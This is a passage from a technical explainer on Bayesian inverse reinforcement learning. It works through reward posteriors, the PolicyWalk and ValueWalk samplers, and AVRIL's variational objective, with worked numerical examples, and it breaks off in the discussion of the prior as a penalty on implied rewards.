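# Scalable approximate Bayesian inference over reward functions

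## What the reward posterior is and why it is expensive to compute

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to an agent, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from demonstrations, provided by a driver, a doctor or a simulated robot, to a reward function that explains them. Most such algorithms return one reward function, but the Bayesian kind returns a probability distribution over all the candidates, called the reward posterior.

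*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists navigation in Google Maps and autonomous vehicles in heavy traffic among the existing applications of non-Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and notes that this work generally learns a single estimate of the reward. Bayesian methods have been hard to scale to such problems. The reward posterior can be written in one line, but evaluating it for each candidate reward requires solving a separate planning problem, and a standard sampler has to solve thousands of them.

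### States, actions and Q-values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy specifies how the agent acts in each state. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 7.29 to the return.

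The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E averages over where the action might lead. Q stands on both sides, so nobody can simply read the Q-values off the rewards. An algorithm has to start from a guess and apply the equation again and again until the numbers settle. This is forward planning, and once it has finished, the optimal policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The opposite direction is much easier. Given the optimal Q-values, one subtraction recovers the reward:

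R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

That formula is the inverse Bellman operator.

### Behaviour as evidence

To learn about rewards from actions, one needs an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. Perfect optimality is too strict, since a single slip would rule out the true reward. The common alternative is the Boltzmann likelihood, under which better actions are more probable and mistakes remain possible:

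P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in the state. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the demonstrator almost always picks the best action. If β = 2 and the state has two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 0.88.

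Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), put this kind of likelihood into Bayes' rule. Start with a prior, a distribution over reward functions that expresses what seems plausible before seeing any behaviour. Multiply the prior probability of each reward function by the probability it gives to every demonstrated action. Rescale so that everything sums to one:

posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × product over demonstrations of P(a | s, R)

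The prior can encode existing knowledge about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states should have negligible reward, and a distribution with peaks at both ends of the reward range when only a few states are goals.

### A decision small enough to solve exactly

The calculation is short when an agent faces a single decision between "stop", which ends the episode with reward 0, and "go", which ends it with an unknown reward r. Suppose the prior for r is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, β is 2, and an observer sees the agent choose "go" once.

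There is nothing to plan here, because the episode ends at once: the Q-value of "go" is r and that of "stop" is 0. The Boltzmann likelihood of "go" is therefore sigmoid(2r), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the reward posterior is proportional to the normal density times sigmoid(2r). Its mean is about 0.61 and its standard deviation about 0.80. It leaves a 22% probability that r is negative, in which case the agent made a mistake. (These figures, and those for the same example below, are an original calculation by numerical integration. They come from no published paper.)

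One observation has moved the mean by more than half a standard deviation but barely narrowed the distribution. We would hope for both effects from a method that should update only as far as the evidence supports.

The example also shows a mistake in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 formulation. They write the likelihood as exp(β · Q) divided by a normalising constant, then drop the constant because their sampler needs only ratios. But the denominator of the Boltzmann formula contains the Q-values of all the actions, so it changes with the reward. Dropping it here would turn the likelihood into exp(2r) and the posterior into a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, which puts far too much probability on "go" being good. Later work, including Chan and van der Schaar's *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), keeps the full denominator.

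### Many rewards, one behaviour

In the one-decision example, all the uncertainty comes from scarce data. A thousand more observations would show how often the agent picks "go", and that frequency would give a close estimate of r. In larger problems, more data may not settle the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour an optimal agent could show. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which the demonstrator's preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the choice.

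The Boltzmann likelihood removes some of this ambiguity, because how often the demonstrator makes a mistake is evidence of how bad the mistake is. However, rewards that differ only by potential shaping remain indistinguishable. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the discounted rewards along a trajectory are summed, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every Q-value in state s therefore shifts by −Φ(s). This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, so the demonstrator's choice probabilities don't change.

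Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed. However many demonstrations come from one environment, only the prior can distinguish between such rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reach a similar conclusion for a closely related model of the demonstrator, and show that observing behavior under the same reward with two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, helps resolve the ambiguity.

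The leftover ambiguity matters very little as long as the reward is used in the environment where the algorithm learned it. Skalse and Abate show that all rewards that produce the same Boltzmann policy there also rank every policy in the same order. This guarantee disappears if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly. Two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can then be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. A single estimate would hide this, because it doesn't show that an equally good explanation could lead to different behaviour.

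Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss, so the mean is enough for choosing a policy by that criterion. The proof uses the fact that a fixed policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so averaging its return over the posterior gives the same number as computing its return under the mean reward. In the one-decision example, the best choice under the mean reward is "go", since 0.61 is greater than 0. But the mean does not capture the 22% chance that "stop" would have been better. Anyone who cares about bad outcomes, or who wants to know which demonstration to ask for next, also needs the spread of the posterior. Even a user who wants only the mean has to compute or approximate the posterior first, because the mean is a property of that distribution.

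A narrow posterior can still be wrong, because Bayesian inference assumes that the model of the demonstrator is correct. Skalse and Abate find that the Boltzmann model is fairly robust to errors in β, since a wrong β only rescales the reward inferred from the demonstrator's full policy. But even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the reward, and computing the posterior more accurately does not correct them.

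### PolicyWalk, one step at a time

Nobody can calculate the posterior by direct integration when more than a few rewards are unknown. A grid of ten reward values for each of 100 states would have 10^100 points. The standard response is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move through the space of possible reward functions, spending time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The points visited serve as samples, and their average approximates the posterior mean. At each step, the method compares the current point with a proposed neighbour. If the neighbour has higher posterior probability, the method moves there. If it has lower probability, the method moves with a chance equal to the neighbour's probability divided by the current point's, and otherwise stays where it is. The unknown constant in front of the posterior cancels in this ratio, so there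 is no need to calculate it.

PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced, applies the rule to rewards. It keeps a current reward vector, with one number per state, and the optimal policy for it. One step goes like this:

1. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random, on a grid with a fixed spacing.
2. Work out the value of every action under the new rewards, assuming that the agent keeps following the old policy. For a fixed policy this takes only a system of linear equations.
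3. If the old policy already picks the best action everywhere, it is still optimal and the values from the previous step are the Q-values. If some other action now looks better, run forward planning again, starting from the old policy.
4. Use the Q-values to compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, multiply by the prior, and accept or reject the new rewards.

In the one-decision example, suppose the sampler is at r = 0.2 and proposes r = 0.7. The prior density falls by a factor of 0.80, while the likelihood of "go" rises from 0.60 to 0.80, a factor of 1.34. The product is 1.07, which is greater than 1, so the sampler accepts the move. It would accept the reverse move 93% of the time. After thousands of such moves, most of them small, the sampled values approximate the posterior, which has mean 0.61.

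Step 3 saves computation because neighbouring rewards often share an optimal policy. Where they don't, the new policy usually differs only a little from the old one, so a few rounds of planning are enough. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated demonstrators that were good but imperfect. It recovered both the rewards and the resulting policies better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. On a 16-state problem, they also plotted the sampled rewards and the rewards that had produced the same trajectory, and the two sets of points looked similar.

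They also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the sampler needs grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as states are added. This restriction seems to matter, although they treat it as harmless because rewards can be rescaled afterwards. The likelihood depends on β times the Q-values, so shrinking the rewards at a fixed β means assuming a demonstrator who acts almost at random in large problems. Raising β to compensate brings back a factor in the bound that grows exponentially with the number of states. The bound also covers only the number of steps, and each step may require solving a planning problem.

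### When one solve takes hours

Planning slows inference even on a small grid. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses MCMC to sort demonstrations from several people into groups with different rewards. Its test world has 100 states, and each call to the planner applies a version of the Bellman equation 100 times. A run of 500 sweeps through the data took 134 seconds. Eight parallel workers made a shorter run 4.79 times faster, but the sorting became much less accurate because of how the program merged their results. The authors think they can repair this flaw. Even then, more processors would only divide the running time by some factor, and every likelihood evaluation would still require solving a planning problem.

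This computation time rises steeply with the number of states. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed PolicyWalk on grids and found that the time per effective sample rose from under a second with 9 states to about four minutes with 144. When states are camera images or patient records, there are too many to store one number for each in a table. Forward planning then means training a neural network by reinforcement learning, which Chan and van der Schaar point out easily takes hours for one reward function. At an hour each, ten thousand proposals would take nearly fourteen months.

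PolicyWalk's computational savings don't carry over to continuous problems either. Step 2 needs the value of every action in every state, and a continuous problem has infinitely many of these. Step 3 needs a planner that reliably finds the optimum, but a neural network gives an approximation of uncertain quality, and any error in the Q-values directly affects the ratio used to decide whether to accept a proposal. The sampler also can't try its proposals in parallel, because each one starts from where the last one ended. Successive samples are so similar that many of them together may carry only as much information as one independent draw. On the 9-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples from PolicyWalk, compared with 1,000 from samplers that use the slope of the posterior to make longer jumps.

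### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling one

Variational inference drops the wandering altogether. It picks a convenient family of distributions, such as all normal distributions, and searches for the member q that lies closest to the posterior. "Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they coincide. The divergence to the posterior is as hard to evaluate as the posterior itself, but there is a way round that. For demonstrations D,

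log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO(q) = E_q[ log p(D | R) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left-hand side, the log of the overall probability of the demonstrations, doesn't depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, while the second penalises moving away from the prior.

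In the one-decision example, "go" and "stop" are equally likely before any observation, so log p(D) is log(1/2), or −0.693, and no q can score higher. Leaving q at the prior scores −1.068. A normal distribution with the exact posterior's mean and standard deviation, 0.61 and 0.80, scores −0.696, so it is a nearly perfect fit here. But no normal distribution is a good match for a posterior with two separate peaks, and the optimiser will still return the best one it finds. MCMC makes no assumption about the posterior's shape and, given enough time, draws from the true posterior. Variational inference is usually much faster because it turns the problem into the kind of optimisation that neural-network software handles well.

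Variational inference alone does not remove the need for planning. The first term of the ELBO still contains the likelihood, which depends on Q-values, so every reward drawn from q requires solving the planning problem. If anything, the computation becomes heavier, because improving q requires the gradient of the Q-values with respect to the reward, which means differentiating through the entire planning run. Chan and van der Schaar call this extremely impractical.

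### Ways around the planner

The least computationally demanding way around this problem is to propose Q-values instead of rewards, because the Bellman equation makes it easier to compute rewards from Q-values than the reverse. The likelihood can then be computed directly from the Q-values, and the inverse Bellman operator gives the reward needed for the prior. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) do this with MCMC, and their 2026 method uses variational inference. Chan and van der Schaar train a single Q-function alongside a distribution over rewards and penalise inconsistency between them, which is fast but leaves out uncertainty about the Q-values.

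Another option is to use people's rankings of whole trajectories as evidence instead of demonstrated actions. Scoring these trajectories under a candidate reward requires only summing the rewards along each one, with no planning. However, someone must provide the rankings.

One can also do the planning beforehand, by solving the problem for a collection of rewards, recording the behaviour each one produces, and learning from those pairs how probable any behaviour is under any reward. Mandyam and colleagues (2023) did this with kernel density estimation, which smooths a set of examples into a continuous distribution. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) judge that this method can still handle only very small problems.

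Cruder methods can also approximate the posterior. One can train several reward models from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. One can also measure how much a single network's output varies when parts of it are switched off at random (dropout), or fit a bell curve centred on the single best-fitting reward (a Laplace approximation). These methods need a handful of training runs at most, while PolicyWalk needs thousands of solves, but it is hard to know how closely their spread matches that of the reward posterior without comparing them against the exact answer.

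## Sampling Q-values and reading off the rewards

Bajgar and colleagues (2024) introduced ValueWalk, an MCMC method that samples Q-values instead of rewards and so never has to call a planner. For a problem with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, this can give samples from the exact reward posterior. The published version departs from exact sampling in one place even in this setting, and in several more when the states are continuous.

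### One subtraction instead of a planning run

The inverse Bellman operator is very easy to compute. Suppose γ is 0.9, the action "go" in state A has a Q-value of 5, and it leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 6. The reward for "go" is then 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4.

Computing Q-values from rewards takes longer than computing rewards from Q-values, even in a tiny problem. In a variant of the one-decision example, "go" gives reward r and returns the agent to the same choice, while "stop" still ends the episode with reward 0. If r is 0.4, the agent does best to keep going forever, and the Q-value of "go" is 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. A planner that starts from zero and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly needs 44 rounds to come within 1% of this value. Recovering the reward from the Q-value takes one line: 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4.

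The subtraction also works for any Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) note that expected rewards and optimal Q-values correspond one to one when γ is below 1. Any list of numbers, one for each state and action, is therefore the optimal Q-function of exactly one reward function. A sampler can propose any Q-values without first checking that they satisfy the Bellman equation, because the reward it computes from them makes the equation true.

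Garg and colleagues had already used the same shortcut outside Bayesian inference. Their *IQ-Learn* (2021) uses a softened version of the operator to learn a single Q-function from demonstrations without an inner planning loop. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that fitting the demonstrations can't determine a unique reward, because adding a number c(s) to every Q-value in state s doesn't affect that part of the objective. This shift is again potential shaping, so it doesn't change the Boltzmann likelihood either, and in ValueWalk only the prior limits how far the samples can drift in these directions.

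### One step of ValueWalk

In the finite case, the sampler knows the transition probabilities and evaluates a proposal as follows:

1. Propose a vector Q, with one number for each state and action.
2. Find the best action in each state under Q. Build a matrix P whose entry for the pairs (s, a) and (s′, a′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a if a′ is the best action in s′, and zero otherwise.
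3. Compute all the rewards at once as R = (I − γP)Q, where I is the identity matrix. This is the inverse Bellman operator applied to every state and action.
4. Evaluate the prior density at R and multiply it by the determinant of I − γP.
5. Evaluate the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations directly from Q.
6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5 to get the posterior density of Q, up to a constant.

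The sampler then accepts or rejects Q and R together. None of these steps involves planning, and differentiating through them takes little computation. Bajgar and colleagues use the derivatives for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that treats the current point as a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. Each step gives the ball a random push, uses the slope of the landscape to follow its path for a while, and proposes the point where it ends up. That point can be far from the start and still have a good chance of being accepted. Bajgar and colleagues use a variant of HMC called NUTS, which stops the simulated path when it starts to double back.

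The number of sampled values has to match the number of unknown rewards. A grid with 9 states and 4 actions has 36 Q-values, but if the reward depends only on the state, there are 9 rewards, and most vectors of 36 Q-values don't correspond to any such reward. In that case, ValueWalk samples one value per state, V(s), which is the Q-value of the best action there. The reward is V(s) minus γ times the expected value of the next state under the best action. All the grid experiments in the 2024 paper use this version, so they sample state values rather than Q-values.

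A similar problem arises when the prior allows only a restricted family of rewards, such as those with a few adjustable parameters, because almost every proposed Q-vector would then imply a reward outside the family. The experiments in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which selects the demonstrations that would be most informative, fit this limitation. They use PolicyWalk in an environment with structured rewards and ValueWalk, as the faster method, where every state has its own random reward.

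### Why the prior needs a determinant

The prior in step 4 is a density over rewards, but the sampler moves among Q-values, and the two spaces have different scales. In the looped example, a positive Q-value for "go" is ten times the reward. Q-values between 4 and 5 correspond to rewards between 0.4 and 0.5, so they should receive the probability that the prior gives to those rewards. The density over Q-values is therefore the density over rewards multiplied by 0.1. If the Q-value of "go" is negative, the agent stops at the next opportunity, so the reward equals the Q-value and the factor is 1.

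With many states, the same change of scale is a ratio of volumes, given by the determinant of I − γP. This determinant is always positive, and it stays constant as long as the best action in every state stays the same. Under the general conditions in Stan's *Reparameterization and Change of Variables*, a guide to a popular program for Bayesian sampling, the conversion must be one-to-one and differentiable, and the density must include the absolute value of the determinant. ValueWalk with a true maximum meets these conditions except where two actions tie for best, and the set of such points has zero volume.

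Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. The looped example shows when it does matter. Take the same prior as before, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 2, and suppose that an observer sees one "go". (The figures for this example are again an original calculation.)

| | Mean of r | Probability that r is negative |
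|---|---|---|
| With the determinant (exact) | 0.59 | 19% |
| Without the determinant | 0.79 | 2% |

Without the determinant, the sampler gives every positive reward ten times the weight it should have and nearly rules out a mistake by the agent. For example, at a Q-value of −0.5 for "go", the prior density is 0.352, the determinant is 1 and the likelihood is 0.269, for a product of 0.095. At a Q-value of 4, the reward is 0.4, the prior density is 0.368, the determinant is 0.1 and the likelihood is almost 1, for a product of 0.037. A sampler that compares the two should move from the first to the second only 39% of the time, but without the determinant it would always move.

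Omitting the determinant is harmless here once there is more data. After ten observations of "go", the probability of a negative r is below 0.01% with or without the determinant. Only one optimal policy remains plausible, so the determinant is the same for practically every sample and cancels from the ratios. This may explain the finding of Bajgar and colleagues, who had 50 demonstration steps on a grid of 9 states. Where the demonstrations leave the optimal policy uncertain, dropping the determinant amounts to choosing a different prior that favours rewards under which the agent keeps returning to the same few states.

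### What the theorem proves

Bajgar and colleagues prove that the rewards computed during sampling form a valid Markov chain for the reward posterior if the sampler satisfies detailed balance for the Q-value posterior, with the determinant included. Detailed balance means that a chain that has reached equilibrium moves from Q to Q′ as often as from Q′ to Q. Converting Q-values to rewards rescales the densities of the moves and the posterior by the same determinants, which cancel, so detailed balance holds for the rewards too.

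The reward posterior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain, so once the samples follow it, they continue to do so. If the chain can also reach every region of positive probability, its samples will approach the posterior from any starting point. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, so evidence on speed has to come from experiments. The theorem also requires the correct determinant and only one set of Q-values for each reward.

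### Timings on three grids

The main test compares the time per effective sample of ValueWalk and PolicyWalk on grids with 9, 36 and 144 states. This is the time needed to gather as much information as one independent draw carries. Bajgar and colleagues also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC, which separates the benefit of better proposals from that of sampling Q-values.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
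|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times faster than the original PolicyWalk. HMC alone makes PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, so better proposals account for that part of the gain. Sampling values instead of rewards accounts for the remaining factor of 24. The factor of 320 therefore overstates what the inverse Bellman operator contributes, though 24 is still a large gain, up from 4 on the smallest grid. ValueWalk's own time hardly rises between 36 and 144 states, but three grid sizes are too few to tell whether that would continue.

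Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on reward samples from the 9-state grid checked whether ValueWalk, the faster method, gives the same answer as PolicyWalk. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was above 0.2 for each of the nine rewards, so the tests found no significant difference.

This is good evidence that neither sampler contains a gross error, but with 1,000 samples from ValueWalk, the test would often miss gaps smaller than about 4 percentage points. It also covers only one reward at a time, while much of the information in this posterior is in how the rewards vary together. The demonstrator in this grid heads for a goal in the corner, where the episode ends. A positive reward at the goal would explain that, but so would negative rewards everywhere else, which make it worthwhile to end the episode early. In the samples, the goal's reward is negative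 only when other rewards are also negative. Two samplers could produce the same distribution for each of the nine rewards but differ in that relationship.

### A softmax where the maximum should be

The algorithm as printed uses the highest Q-value among the next actions, but Bajgar and colleagues ran it with a softmax because HMC works best with smooth functions. The softmax averages the next Q-values with weights proportional to exp(αQ), and this average approaches the maximum as α grows. The coefficient α is separate from the demonstrator's β.

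As expected, the softmax makes the rewards slightly wrong, but it also makes the determinant wrong. When a Q-value rises, the weighted average changes both because the value is higher and because it receives more weight. The matrix P contains the weights but not their rate of change. For an action with Q-value Q and weight w, where the average is m, the correct entry uses w · (1 + α(Q − m)) instead of w.

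In the looped example with γ = 0.9, the error is worst when the Q-value of "go" is 2.4/α. The formula gives a change-of-scale factor of 0.17 there, but the true factor is 0.010, so the sampler gives nearby rewards about 17 times too much weight. At γ = 0.95, the correspondence between rewards and Q-values is no longer one-to-one. With α = 1, Q-values of 0.96, 2.62 and 5.61 for "go" all give a reward of 0.30, for which the optimal Q-value is actually 6. Raising α reduces the overall error by confining the distortion to a narrower band of Q-values, but the factor is still as wrong as before at the worst point in that band.

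This possibility was known from planning. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives a two-state problem with γ = 0.98 where the softmax average leads to two different sets of Q-values for the same rewards. The paper recommends an operator called mellowmax, the logarithm of the average of exp(αQ), divided by α. The derivatives of mellowmax are exactly the softmax weights, so the determinant in step 4 would be correct for it, and each reward would have only one set of Q-values. These would still be softened Q-values, though, not the optimal ones in the Boltzmann likelihood.

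The other remedy is to keep the true maximum. The posterior density then jumps wherever the best action changes, by a factor of ten in the looped example. *Nonparametric Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021) notes that ordinary HMC remains correct for densities with jumps, but that it may reject most proposals and converge extremely slowly. Storing the determinant between steps would partly make up for this, since it changes only when the best action changes somewhere. With a softmax, the matrix changes at every step.

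So the algorithm is exact with a true maximum and its determinant, but only approximately exact in the smoothed version. The agreement with PolicyWalk on the 9-state grid suggests that the error was small there. The error would be more worrying where γ is close to 1 and the demonstrations leave several actions nearly tied.

The method can be exact without known transition probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues also describe a finite version that samples the transition probabilities along with the Q-values, using a prior over those probabilities and a likelihood for the observed moves. This version gives a joint posterior over rewards and dynamics, but it has many more unknowns.

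### What changes with continuous states

When states are continuous, a table can't hold a Q-value for each one, so ValueWalk represents the Q-function with a neural network and samples the network's weights. For each setting of the weights, it applies the inverse Bellman operator at a chosen set of states and actions and checks how plausible the resulting rewards are under the prior. The prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar rewards. ValueWalk computes the likelihood as before.

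This version has no determinant, and there is no obvious one to use, because the number of weights generally differs from the number of evaluation points and many settings of the weights produce the same Q-function (swapping two hidden units changes nothing). But the mapping from weights to rewards still changes scale, so without a determinant the samples depend on how the network is parameterized. For example, storing the logarithm of a weight instead of the weight itself would give a different posterior from the same data and stated prior. The theorem covers only the finite algorithm, not this version.

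The choice of evaluation points also matters because the prior directly influences the rewards only at those points. Elsewhere, the network extrapolates the rewards. If the points come only from the demonstrations, the method learns little about places the demonstrator avoided, which may include hazards. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that without a model of the environment, ValueWalk would not detect an obstacle that the demonstrator always steers around.

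The inverse Bellman operator also needs an average over next states. ValueWalk can draw several next states from a simulator and average their values. If it has only recorded trajectories, it uses the single observed next state. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) note that this is exact in a deterministic environment, and that many nearby transitions improve the estimate when outcomes are random.

That reassurance is only partly convincing. Suppose that an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. At γ = 0.9, the correct amount to subtract from the Q-value is 4.5, but a single observation gives either 9 or 0. These errors cancel when the rewards are averaged, but a normal prior penalises the square of each reward, and the noise adds 4.5², or about 20, to that square on average. The prior therefore pushes the sampler away from Q-functions in which the possible next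 states differ greatly in value, even if the rewards are plausible.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the continuous version on three standard simulations: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a spacecraft. They used the single-transition estimate to match the conditions under which Chan and van der Schaar had tested AVRIL, their variational method. The apprentice took the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples. Both it and AVRIL came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 trajectories, but the apprentice reached that level with fewer trajectories than AVRIL needed. Its predictions of held-out actions became more accurate and more confident as it received more data, as expected of a posterior. No exact posterior is available for these tasks, so the results show that the samples are useful for choosing actions, but not how accurate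 the spread of the rewards is.

A ValueWalk run took between 2 and 19 hours, mostly on a single graphics card, while AVRIL converged in 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk was slower even though its networks were smaller, with 8 hidden units for the pole and two layers of 24 for the spacecraft, compared with two layers of 64 for AVRIL. Removing the planner reduces the computation for each evaluation, but the sampler still needs thousands of steps, each with many gradient calculations.

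Bajgar and colleagues suggest using ValueWalk in an exploratory phase to learn the posterior's shape before fitting a faster variational approximation. On their 9-state grid, the samples were skewed, some rewards were tightly correlated, and some pairs of rewards had a sharp boundary that no normal distribution could reproduce.

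## Variational inference with a single Q-function

ValueWalk takes hours because it draws thousands of samples one after another. Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, instead trains two neural networks once, in a few minutes. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the other outputs Q-values. AVRIL needs only recorded demonstrations and no simulator, because its main intended use was medicine, where nobody can let a half-trained policy try treatments on patients.

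AVRIL learns only one Q-function, though. The exact reward posterior covers many reward functions, each with its own Q-function. As a result, the spread of AVRIL's approximate posterior depends heavily on a setting that Bayes' rule does not determine.

### Two networks and a penalty

The first network, called the reward encoder, takes a state (or a state and an action) and outputs the mean μ and variance v of a normal distribution over its reward. The second network takes a state and outputs a Q-value for each action. It also serves as the apprentice policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value.

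To keep the two networks consistent, AVRIL uses the recorded steps. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and the next action a′. The Q-network implies a reward for that step:

implied reward = Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′)

This quantity is called the temporal-difference residual. Suppose γ is 0.9, the recorded action has a Q-value of 5 and the next recorded action has a Q-value of 4. The implied reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. AVRIL computes how probable 1.4 is under the encoder's distribution for that step. If that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is small when its mean is 1 and large when its mean is −2. A weight λ sets how strongly AVRIL penalises disagreement between the two networks.

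The implied reward resembles the inverse Bellman operator, but it uses the action that the demonstrator actually took next, not the best one. If the best next action were worth 6, the inverse Bellman operator would give −0.4 instead of 1.4. The difference arises because Chan and van der Schaar use a slightly different model of the demonstrator. They define the likelihood through the Q-values of the demonstrator's own policy, which take its later mistakes into account.

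Chan and van der Schaar argue that an encoder gives a reward for any state, whereas computing rewards directly from the Q-network, as some earlier imitation methods did, gives them only at recorded steps. For states far from the demonstrations, however, the encoder's rewards are extrapolations.

The paper also discusses whether the reward should depend on the action. With a state-only reward, the Q-network has to account for the consequences of each action. A reward that depends on the action can capture some of this information instead, which makes the policy worse but may make the reward easier to interpret.

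### From the ELBO to the objective

Ordinary variational inference would maximise

ELBO(q) = E_q[ Σ log P(a | s, R) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where the sum runs over the recorded steps. To avoid a planning run for every reward function drawn from q, AVRIL instead maximises

Σ { log P(a | s, Q) − KL( q(R(s, a)) ‖ prior ) + λ · log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) ) }

over the parameters of both networks at once. Each of the three terms departs from the ELBO.

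The largest departure is in the likelihood, where a single Q-network replaces the average over many sets of Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this "theoretically suspect", since Q-values belong to one reward function and no ordinary Q-function can reflect a distribution over reward functions. They settle for a Q-function that reflects the expected reward.

That is a reasonable basis for choosing actions, given Ramachandran and Amir's proof about the mean reward, but a poor one for measuring uncertainty. In the one-decision example, the log-likelihood at the single value 0.60 is −0.26. A normal distribution with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.79 gives a lower average, −0.47, because some of the rewards it covers are negative and make the choice of "go" unlikely. Spreading out the distribution therefore carries a penalty of 0.21. Ordinary variational inference narrows q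 to reduce this penalty, which AVRIL's likelihood lacks.

*X-KD* (2026), a paper on training small language models from large ones, points out that AVRIL's likelihood doesn't contain the reward distribution. With only the first two terms, the encoder would return the prior and the Q-network would be an ordinary classifier that predicts the demonstrator's actions. The third term has to connect the two.

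Chan and van der Schaar first write that term as a constraint that the implied rewards be sufficiently probable under q, with ε as the threshold. They then replace the constraint with a penalty, and the threshold with the weight λ. Bayes' rule fixes the balance between likelihood and prior in the ELBO but doesn't determine λ, so the user has to choose its value.

The prior term changes too. Chan and van der Schaar start from a Gaussian process prior over the whole reward function, but their objective compares q with the prior separately at each recorded step. It therefore ignores correlations between rewards in different states, such as those in ValueWalk's samples on the 9-state grid.

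Training both networks together also means that the reward changes while the Q-network learns. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which applies AVRIL to language models, notes that reinforcement learning normally holds the reward fixed while the Q-values settle.

### The prior as a penalty on implied rewards

Chan and van der Schaar prove a proposition about what the prior term does to the Q-network. For a standard normal prior, the divergence at one step is

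KL( N(μ, v) ‖ N(0, 1) ) = ½μ² + ½(v − 1 − log v)

If the encoder's mean equals the implied reward, the first part becomes ½(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))². The prior then penalises the squared reward that the Q-network implies, and the rest depends only on the variance. They call this a sparsity regulariser because it encourages rewards close to zero. (A squared penalty shrinks rewards without setting any of them exactly to zero, so "shrinkage" would be a more precise word.)

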